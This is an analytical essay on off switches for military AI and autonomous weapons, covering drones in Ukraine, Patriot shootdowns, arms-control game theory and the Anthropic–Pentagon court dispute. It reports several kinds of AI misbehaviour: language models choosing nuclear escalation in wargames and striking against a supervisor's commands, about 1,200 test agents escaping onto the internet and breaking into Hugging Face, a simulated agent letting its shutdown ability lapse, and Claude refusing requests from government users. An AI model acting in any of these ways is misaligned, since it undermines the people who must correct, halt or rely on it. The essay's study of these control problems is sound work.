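Evidence about lost radio links comes from Ukraine, where most attack drones were at first piloted remotely and needed a constant signal. Watling and Reynolds (2025), of the British defence think tank RUSI, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

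Neither figure measures how often stop orders fail. Watling and Reynolds counted failures of every kind, including those due to the pilot's skill, and Bondar's comparison was not a controlled trial. But if autonomy improves the odds even half as much as Bondar estimated, commanders have a strong reason to adopt it, regardless of its effect on the off switch.

In the usual form of onboard targeting, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Both armies were already using such drones, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). A pilot who notices a civilian can call off the attack while the link to the drone works. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on to its target, so jamming meant to protect the defenders can remove the last chance to call off the attack.

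Some crews control their drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which lets a stop order get through even when radio is jammed. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it isn't a general solution.

Some newer drones need no pilot at any stage. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes the Russian V2U, which observers have seen fly through jammed areas, select targets on its own and use visual markings to coordinate with other drones.

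Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a test two years earlier in which drones were sent to destroy anything in a given area. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns the company that made them, said, "There is no connection to the drone at all", according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that the test used ten drones and killed at least two people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed.

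That caution seems right, because the account comes from a manufacturer and the drones sent back no video, so someone else would have had to see what they hit. If the account is accurate, though, *The Tragedy of Productivity* was probably wrong that, by the end of 2025, no weapon had identified and pursued several kinds of target by itself.

The physical evidence is better for an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer reports that a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. Its operators had programmed it to go to the station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Investigators found no antenna but did find a small Nvidia computer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. Its files were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials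 said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. The officials belong to one side of the war, but they also showed reporters the debris of two Russian AI-guided drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. That supports the officials' general account of these drones but doesn't confirm the details of this attack.

Nobody could have called off the Zaporizhzhia drone, because it had no means of receiving an order. An artillery shell can't receive one either, but it lands soon after someone aims it at a particular place. A drone that looks for its own target can fly for much longer after the last human decision, so more can change before it strikes.

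### Seconds to decide

Even over a perfect link, a stop order can't prevent harm done before it arrives. Suppose the twenty harbour boats each fire once every ten seconds at vessels they have wrongly identified as hostile. If the officer takes a minute to notice, decide and get an order through, the boats will have fired 120 shots. A faster radio saves little of that minute if the officer spends most of it working out what is happening.

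On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the jet didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

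The battery also had poor communications because its own equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had to reach battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that a full link would have given them. With only a minute to decide, they had little chance to get that information by a slower route.

Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that an officer had ordered the launchers readied against an apparent missile without realising that the system was in automatic mode. The officer expected the system to wait for another decision, but it fired by default once the launchers were ready.

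The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that with about 41,000 coalition flights and more than 60 Patriot units, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could be fatal.

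These cases only partly support the second premise. In the Tornado case, the battery's crew could have held fire, but they were too rushed and too poorly informed to see that they should. The cause was not a halt order that arrived late. The firing still counts as a missed stop if an officer with the full picture would have prevented it, but better information might have done the crew as much good as a faster switch.

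Financial markets have a way to halt automated trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs sold to one another so quickly that the Dow Jones index fell more than 9% below the previous day's close, with much of the drop in a few minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts the losses at about $1 trillion and notes that human traders worsened the crash by selling in alarm.

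According to the American regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the fall ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a heavily traded futures contract for five seconds. The price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Regulators later introduced similar "circuit breakers" for individual stocks.

Five seconds was enough because the exchange could halt everyone trading the contract there, so no trader had to worry that a rival would keep trading on that exchange during the pause. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out, combat has no equivalent of the exchange. If one navy's boats pause for five seconds, the enemy's boats can fire during the pause.

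The Center proposes that an arms treaty should require every state's military AI to pause when some agreed measure of escalation rises too quickly. The measure might include the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center acknowledges that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying just under the threshold. The pause would also be hard to enforce, because a treaty body cannot block a missile launch the way a stock exchange can refuse to process a trade.

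If people can't halt AI systems in time, it matters whether the systems would hold back on their own. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act.

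Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated an already extreme action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

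GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different crisis scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Each deadline was a fixed number of turns, and the models had plenty of time to think. The result is therefore evidence about how models behave when they are about to lose, and only weak evidence about what happens when events move too fast for people.

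Payne's simulation also doesn't show how the models would respond to a stop order, because Payne describes no superior who could send one. A model that escalates when it is free to choose might still halt at once when told to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a different simulation, by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. However, a command not to strike is different from an order to shut down.

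The game format may also affect how models behave. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, accept that it is debatable how far such results apply to real operations. They conclude, more modestly, that general-purpose models don't automatically develop restraint in a crisis, and Payne's results support that.

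### Where a halted system comes to rest

A stop order that arrives in time can still do harm if the system has no safe state to go to. Suppose ten missiles are heading for a city, and the city's defence battery has destroyed four when it receives an order to halt. The battery stops as ordered, and the other six missiles get through.

Air-defence crews have several kinds of stop order. In American practice, "cease fire" means that a crew stops launching but lets interceptors already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those interceptors too, if the crew can. Commanders can also restrict what a battery may shoot at without switching it off, for example by letting it fire only in self-defence.

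This kind of partial halt leaves the city with some protection, but it relies on the system to tell one target from another. An order to stop shooting at aircraft and keep shooting at missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot had classified it as a missile.

Chemical plants also need a careful halt, for a different reason. As Perez explains, a running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control. Cutting the power suddenly can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Automatic systems can also do this, using sensors to detect dangerous conditions and valves to bring the plant to a safe state. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the plant towards that state.

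Shutting down by default when no order arrives suits a chemical plant because engineers can work out in advance what state a safe shutdown should end in. But attackers can target the shutdown system too. Perez describes Triton, malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring a Saudi petrochemical plant to a safe state. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The plant lost some production, but the same kind of accident in a harbour under attack could let the enemy in.

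AI agents can also need a shutdown sequence. Perez notes that a halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent to other systems. If an agent has ordered two ships to swap places in a narrow channel and then halts after moving one of them, somebody has to deal with the other ship.

A system may also lose its ability to reach a safe state before that ability is needed. In one of Holtman's simulations, an outside process was going to disable an action that the factory agent would need after someone pressed its button. The agent could have prevented this by giving up one car's worth of production, but it didn't, because its design made it plan as though nobody would ever press the button. When Holtman added a penalty for losing the ability to carry out the shutdown behaviour, the agent gave up the production to protect the action. A navy would need a similar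 rule for its boats, so that they keep enough fuel to leave the shipping lane before they switch off.

### Limits set before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders don't need a late stop order if they set good limits beforehand. The navy could tell its boats to stay inside the harbour mouth, attack only armed vessels and return after 30 minutes. A jammer can't block instructions already on board, and nobody has to react in seconds. A limit of ten rounds per boat would cap the mistaken attack by twenty boats at 200 shots, however long the boats were out of contact.

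The idea has a precedent in the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, which prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The 2023 directive's limits on time and area apply a similar principle to much more sophisticated weapons.

Good limits also make it easier to justify letting the boats continue during silence, because the boats can do less harm. If the limits reduce the harm from a missed stop from 100 to 20, while the harm from a false stop stays at 1,000, the boats should halt on silence only if there is more than a 98% chance that the navy wants them to, up from 91% without the limits.

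But each limit depends on something that can fail. A limit on area needs accurate navigation. An enemy may spoof satellite signals, although a drone can navigate without them by comparing its camera view with stored images, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did. A limit on targets needs accurate recognition, and the Patriot's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a friendly jet.

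The Zaporizhzhia drone had limits on both place and target, but three people still died. Its operators chose a civilian target, so a drone that followed their instructions more closely would not have protected anyone at the petrol station. The limits also didn't account for people near the drone's path. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim", and argues that once an enemy jams a drone, a court deciding who was responsible can consider only the decisions made before launch. A human pilot with a working link might have seen the student and turned away, though one ordered to hit the station might not have.

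Limits set in advance also can't respond to events after the boats have left, such as a ceasefire, an enemy crew's surrender or a hospital ship entering the harbour. Shorter missions reduce this problem more reliably than better descriptions of the target, since a clock inside a boat is hard to jam. A boat that comes home every half hour can receive new orders at the dock even if the enemy has blocked every radio channel. However, the navy will need more boats to keep the harbour covered, and it can't use short missions for a weapon that has to stay at sea for a month.

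## Why an owner may weaken the switch on purpose

So far we have assumed that the navy wants its stop orders to work. The third premise is that rivalry rewards owners who weaken the switch. This could be true even if the boats always obeyed and the radio never failed. An owner might weaken the switch to make a weapon faster, to leave the enemy no switch to attack, or to make a threat more believable.

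### Speed, and a switch the enemy cannot use

An unused off switch doesn't slow a weapon down. The delay comes from waiting for a person to approve an attack or giving them a few seconds to forbid it. An owner in a hurry can therefore keep the switch but remove the wait, or assign one officer so many boats to watch that the switch is rarely useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace slower human operators, and that holding back may come to seem irresponsible.

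An owner may weaken the switch without changing the weapon's official description. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, complain that "human in the loop" used to imply hands-on remote control but increasingly describes a person who presses "go" with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

Besides forging orders over the stop link, as Strategic Air Command feared, an enemy can threaten or bribe the person who holds the code. An owner may remove the switch altogether to prevent this. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock. Time locks on bank vaults serve much the same purpose, since a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who can't open the door. If the harbour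 commander had no way to halt the boats, the enemy would have no reason to kidnap the commander.

A footnote in Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes two European countries that told their soldiers in advance to disregard orders to stand down. In April 1940 Switzerland told every soldier that the country would fight if attacked, and that any order to the contrary, from any source, was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop in the government's name was false. Norway had learned to distrust such orders on the day Germany invaded in 1940, when the fascist politician Vidkun Quisling declared himself head of the government on the radio and cancelled the mobilisation.

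The Norwegian directive would have defeated another Quisling. It would also have told officers to ignore a lawful government that had decided to surrender.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Schelling mainly studied how to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Suppose the enemy thinks the navy would rather lose the harbour than fight a long war over it. A threat to fight then sounds like a bluff, because the enemy expects the navy to back down once enemy ships appear.

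Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army with a bridge behind it may retreat, so the enemy keeps advancing to see whether it will. If the army burns the bridge, it has to fight, and the enemy must decide whether to start the battle. Schelling also gave the example of a person visibly carrying explosives, who may deter an attacker better by having no control over whether the explosives go off.

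A navy could try the same thing by announcing that its boats have no off switch. This might reduce its expected losses, as in the following invented example. With a switch, there is a 10% chance that the enemy attacks, and an attack does the navy 200 units of harm, for an average of 20. Without a switch, the chance of an attack falls to 1%, but an attack does 1,000 units of harm because nobody can stop the battle, for an average of 10, half the expected harm with a switch.

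However, the boats might also start a battle by mistake. If an officer could use the switch to limit the loss from an accidental battle to 50, instead of the full 1,000, then removing the switch is the worse choice whenever the chance of an accident is above about 1%. The threat can't prevent accidental battles because it works only by deterring an enemy from choosing to fight.

Schelling also pointed out that a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the rival can see and understand it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could do little to frighten the United States. Schelling added that the rival may make its own commitment at the same time. In his example, two people bargaining by post each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and their incompatible offers prevent a sale. Similarly, two navies that removed their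 off switches to frighten each other could end up in a war that neither can stop.

Leaders can also claim a commitment they don't have. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling thought Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time. He accepted that such performances sometimes work but doubted that the American government should depend on them. He also warned that devices like the Swiss and Norwegian orders could be quite dangerous.

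Commitment seems to deserve less weight for AI weapons than the other two motives. An enemy can see a burnt bridge, but it can't see whether a navy has deleted some code or kept a copy. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, suggest that autonomous weapons make threats more credible because a state can use them precisely and cheaply without a large mobilisation. This gives a state a reason to buy the weapons, but not to remove their switches.

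### Two games

Whether removing the off switch benefits an owner also depends on what the rival does. Suppose two rival navies each decide whether to keep or remove the off switch on their boats, without knowing what the other has chosen. The table gives invented scores for two versions of this choice, where higher numbers are better. Game theorists call the first pattern a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

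| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their switches | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one removes its switch | Remover 4, keeper 0 | Remover 3, keeper 0 |
| Both remove their switches | 1 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each navy does better by removing its switch, whatever the other does. Removal scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its switch, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival removes it. Both navies therefore remove their switches and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. More trust would not help, because even a navy certain that its rival will keep its switch scores higher by removing its own.

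In the stag hunt, a navy that removes its switch alone still wins the local fight, but its boats may drag it into a war it didn't want. It therefore scores 3, which is less than the 4 it would get if both kept their switches. Let q be the chance that the rival keeps its switch. Keeping scores 4q on average, and removing scores 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Keeping is better when

4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3.

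If a navy is 90% confident that its rival will keep its switch, keeping its own scores 3.6 and removing it scores 2.9. If a crisis cuts that confidence to 50%, keeping the switch scores 2 and removing it scores 2.5. Both navies may then remove their switches, even though neither wanted to and the weapons haven't changed.

Small drones that hunt other drones are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A runaway drone with a 20-minute battery can do its owner only limited harm, while a fraction of a second may decide a duel. An AI system that controls long-range missiles looks more like a stag hunt, because the owner would suffer badly in a war it couldn't stop. The harbour boats could fit either pattern, depending on whose ships are outside.

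An owner also has less reason to keep an off switch once its soldiers leave direct combat, because a malfunctioning weapon is less of a danger to its owner when no friendly troops are nearby. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude from official statements and announced projects that armed forces intend to pull soldiers back in this way.

In both games, each navy is better off if its *rival* keeps a switch. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes Schelling's observation that the United States wanted a Japanese government able to order its soldiers on Pacific islands to surrender. Even with such a government, the Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda believed that leaflets announcing the surrender were forged, and he stayed in the Philippine jungle until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him in person.

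*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reaches a similar conclusion about AI. It suggests that a country might sensibly insist that its adversaries keep military systems under human control, even if it doesn't trust the people in control.

### Checking a rival's switch

An agreement to keep switches could work in either game if each side could check that the other was complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a navy that secretly removes its switch, and would do so early enough for the rival to remove its own. A navy that cheats then scores 1 if caught and 4 if not, or 4 − 3d on average. Keeping the switch scores 3, so cheating scores lower on average when d is above one third.

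That would be an easy standard for many weapons. The INF Treaty banned a class of nuclear missiles that included the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons each missile emitted. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement.

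*Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, explains why a treaty banning robots that kill would be hard to verify. The difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a few lines of code or a switch, which an owner could remove before an inspection or add afterwards. An off switch is just as easy to alter. A navy could use the switch to stop an autonomous boat in front of foreign inspectors, then load software the next day that disables it.

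*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes studying the monitoring of computing power as a basis for military AI agreements. Such monitoring would not reveal that an owner had removed an off switch, because the switch uses almost no computing power.

Demonstrations could still help in a stag hunt, where neither navy wants to cheat and both mainly need reassurance. If watching the boats halt raises each side's confidence from 50% to 70%, keeping the switch becomes the better choice. The navies would have to weigh this against the risk of showing an enemy how the switch works. Digital signatures reduce that risk because a navy can reveal the design while keeping its private key secret. Inspectors may still learn which radio frequencies to jam.

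### Losing control without deciding to

A government at war may also weaken its off switches without choosing to remove one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. It suggests several ways such wars could lead to the use of poorly controllable AI.

An owner may weaken the off switch because of time pressure or a shortage of people. Testing an AI system and training it to follow its owner's intentions can be slow and expensive, and an army that is losing may decide not to wait. A long war also takes officials and officers away from their ordinary work, so a weak state may hand their jobs in intelligence, coordination and decision-making to AI systems. The systems then gain information and authority while the state loses people who could have noticed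 a fault and stopped it.

The decision may also be hard to reverse. Leaders who expect early use of AI to win the war may build their forces around a system before they understand it. When many AI systems with different owners interact, the interaction can cause a failure even if each system works properly alone. Outsiders may struggle to see what is happening in a war zone or tell whether an AI system caused it. Even if they work it out, perhaps nobody will have both the undisputed authority and the safe access needed to shut the system down.

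These mechanisms are plausible but still need testing. Kempkey and colleagues call this hypothesis the most speculative of their three about such conflicts, and say there is little direct historical or empirical evidence for it. They decline to put numbers on the risk because doing so would suggest false precision. The argument also assumes that the parties to these smaller wars will get AI capable enough to be hard to control. They accept that war might instead make commanders warier of unpredictable systems, and are unsure whether war adds much to the pressure from ordinary competition over AI.

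### Why commanders want to keep control

Commanders have good reasons to want a working switch. A weapon that its owner can't stop can attack the owner's troops, waste ammunition or break a ceasefire. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship, but the torpedo circled back and sank the *Tang*, killing 78 of the 87 men on board.

American policy reflects this preference. The 2023 directive requires that operators be able to deactivate a misbehaving weapon. In 2020, the Defense Department had already adopted a principle it calls "governability", which, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, requires developers to look for unintended consequences in advance and build in ways to deactivate an AI system. A written principle makes quietly removing the off switch harder to justify, though commanders who are losing may not follow it.

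The reasons for keeping control can also grow stronger as a conflict escalates. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for nuclear forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. A force that could survive an attack would give leaders time to check whether a warning was real. In another passage that Isegoria quotes, Schelling says this patience helps both sides, because an enemy who knows the other can wait has less reason to rush. He therefore wanted a country to commit to responding but keep careful control over when and how it did so.

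Suppose, in the stag hunt, that the war becomes more dangerous, so that a navy that removes its switch scores one point less than before, whatever its rival does. Removing it alone now scores 2, and if both remove theirs they score 1 each. Keeping the switch is then better whenever the rival is more than one-third likely to keep its own, down from two-thirds. A navy that thinks its rival is 50% likely to keep its switch should now keep its own, whereas before it should have removed it. Escalation makes rivals trust each other less, which favors removing the switch, but it also makes uncontrolled weapons more frightening, which favors keeping it. The outcome depends on which changes faster.

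Locks on American nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of armed forces resisting a control and later accepting it. A lock prevents a weapon from being used without a code but can't stop one already in flight, so it is not an off switch. But the locks raised the same worry that a safeguard might disable the weapon when its owner needed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Engineers at first called the locks "Prescribed Action Links", then changed the first word to "Permissive", hoping the military would like them better.

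To overcome the resistance, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the spread of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy's order of June 1962, The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), required locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. In advice attached to the memorandum, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost of the full programme at $23.4 million. He thought the locks would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons "during periods of high tension or military combat", and were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable.

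The services then made different choices. Admiral Holland had worked on nuclear warfare for the Navy in the early 1960s. In a letter, *On Crimson Tide* (Naval Submarine League), he recalled that the Air Force chose locks for its Minuteman missiles when it cut launch crews from four people to two. As Holland understood it, nobody outside the Air Force had pushed for the locks. With fewer people in the launch centre, an outside code gave extra protection against an unauthorised launch, so in this case automation increased the demand for control.

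The Navy resisted locks for much longer, arguing that a rogue officer could not manage a submarine launch because it already required too many people to cooperate. After a 1986 Harvard conference on the subject, the Naval Submarine League published an article that still raised the question of whether locks would make Trident missiles less reliable. The Navy eventually installed locks on its submarines, though Holland continued to think that critics undervalued careful selection and training of crews.

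Wiesner told Kennedy that, if circumstances demanded it, leaders could relax the 1962 locks by releasing the combination to the American custodian in the field, which would return the weapon to its earlier state of readiness. Like Frankel's disable code, this option made the safeguard acceptable by letting leaders give it up in an emergency. A navy could similarly fit its boats with an off switch that works throughout peacetime and keep a standing plan to disconnect it when fighting starts.

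## Who has the authority to stop a military AI system

The fourth premise is that authority to stop a military AI system is divided or contested. An off switch that works, and that its owner wants to keep, is still useless if nobody has permission to press it or if the people who could press it disagree.

Being able to halt a system is different from having the right to order a halt. A data-centre technician can cut the power to a general's software but has no right to. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains that American nuclear doctrine uses "nuclear command and control" for the president's authority over nuclear operations and "nuclear command, control, and communications" for the people, equipment and links that carry it out. The doctrine covers decisions to destroy or disable nuclear weapons as well as to fire them. A president could therefore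 order the destruction of an American missile in flight, but the missile has no way to receive the order.

Suppose the harbour boats are part of a larger system. Each boat carries its own steering and firing software. A commercial AI model in a data centre on shore combines radar and camera reports and sends the boats a list of suspected hostile vessels. An ally supplies satellite images. At least six parties could halt some part of this system.

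| Who | What they can halt | Where their right comes from | Why they may not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The boats on the operator's screen | Standing orders | May need permission to leave the harbour open |
| Commander | The whole patrol | Military command | Has to defend the harbour |
| Government | Any operation, through the commander | Constitution and law | Is far away and hears late |
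| AI supplier | The model, if the supplier controls the servers | Contract | May not know how the navy uses the model |
| Data-centre owner | The computers that run the model | Contract | May cut off other customers too |
| Ally | Its satellite images | Agreement between governments | Does not want to weaken a partner |

Within a single armed force, the chain of command largely determines who can order a military AI system stopped. The operator answers to the commander, and the commander answers to the government. Authority is harder to settle when part of the system belongs to a company or another country.

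### One activity, several switches

If the supplier shut down the model ashore, the boats could keep attacking the vessels already on their lists. The model could still send the same list to a coastal missile battery even if the commander halted the boats.

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET, describes the levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system, from chips and power supplies to networks and software. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control there but may not have built the AI system or own it. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader interventions are more likely to disrupt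 people who have nothing to do with the problem.

The right intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that customer. If an agent has escaped without its owner's knowledge, stopping it may require several broad interventions at once, by parties who have never worked together. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever orders the halt has to find out where the incident started, which intervention would do the least damage, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and then check that it worked.

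It can be hard to find out who has the authority to stop an AI system, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents got out onto the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents, but during those four days it didn't know they were the intruders.

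The effect of dividing control depends on whether one party can stop the activity alone. Suppose the navy, the supplier and the ally each recognise a real danger and act on it 80% of the time, and each wrongly calls a halt 2% of the time when there is no danger. If they judge independently, the invented figures give these results:

| Who must act for the system to halt | Missed stop when the danger is real | False stop when there is no danger |
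|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0008% |

Dividing authority among three parties therefore leads to fewer missed stops if any one of them can halt the system, and many more if all three have to act. A rule may require all three to agree, but the system's design can have the same effect if the activity continues until every party has shut down its own part.

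The table also suggests that a commander will find a 5.9% chance of a false stop intolerable in wartime, when one can open the harbour to attack. The commander's easiest way to reduce that chance is to take the switch away from outsiders.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went to court over a similar question. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the background. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using national security versions of Claude since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic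 agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake might do, and that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

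Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the law should set the limits and that no supplier could have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

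On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive military systems.

Anthropic challenged the designation under different laws in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The court also examined whether Anthropic could shut off the military's Claude. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users asked it. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

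The government's account changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim and instead wrote about the risk from new versions of the model. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" an update. The court replied that the Pentagon and its contractors tested every new model before using it, and that many other software suppliers could tamper with an update.

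The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority gave weight to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked. The majority also mentioned a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. It concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

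The fighting directly affected the case. In April the same appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges refused the suspension even though they thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm".

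Neither ruling is necessarily final. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case in October, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

The courts disagreed less about the off switch than their conclusions suggest. The California court found that Anthropic could not access a deployed model to stop it. The appeals court was partly concerned with refusals that Anthropic had built into the model before delivery, which work without anyone intervening. A built-in refusal can look like a false stop to an officer who needs an answer. The California court described a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix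 the problem.

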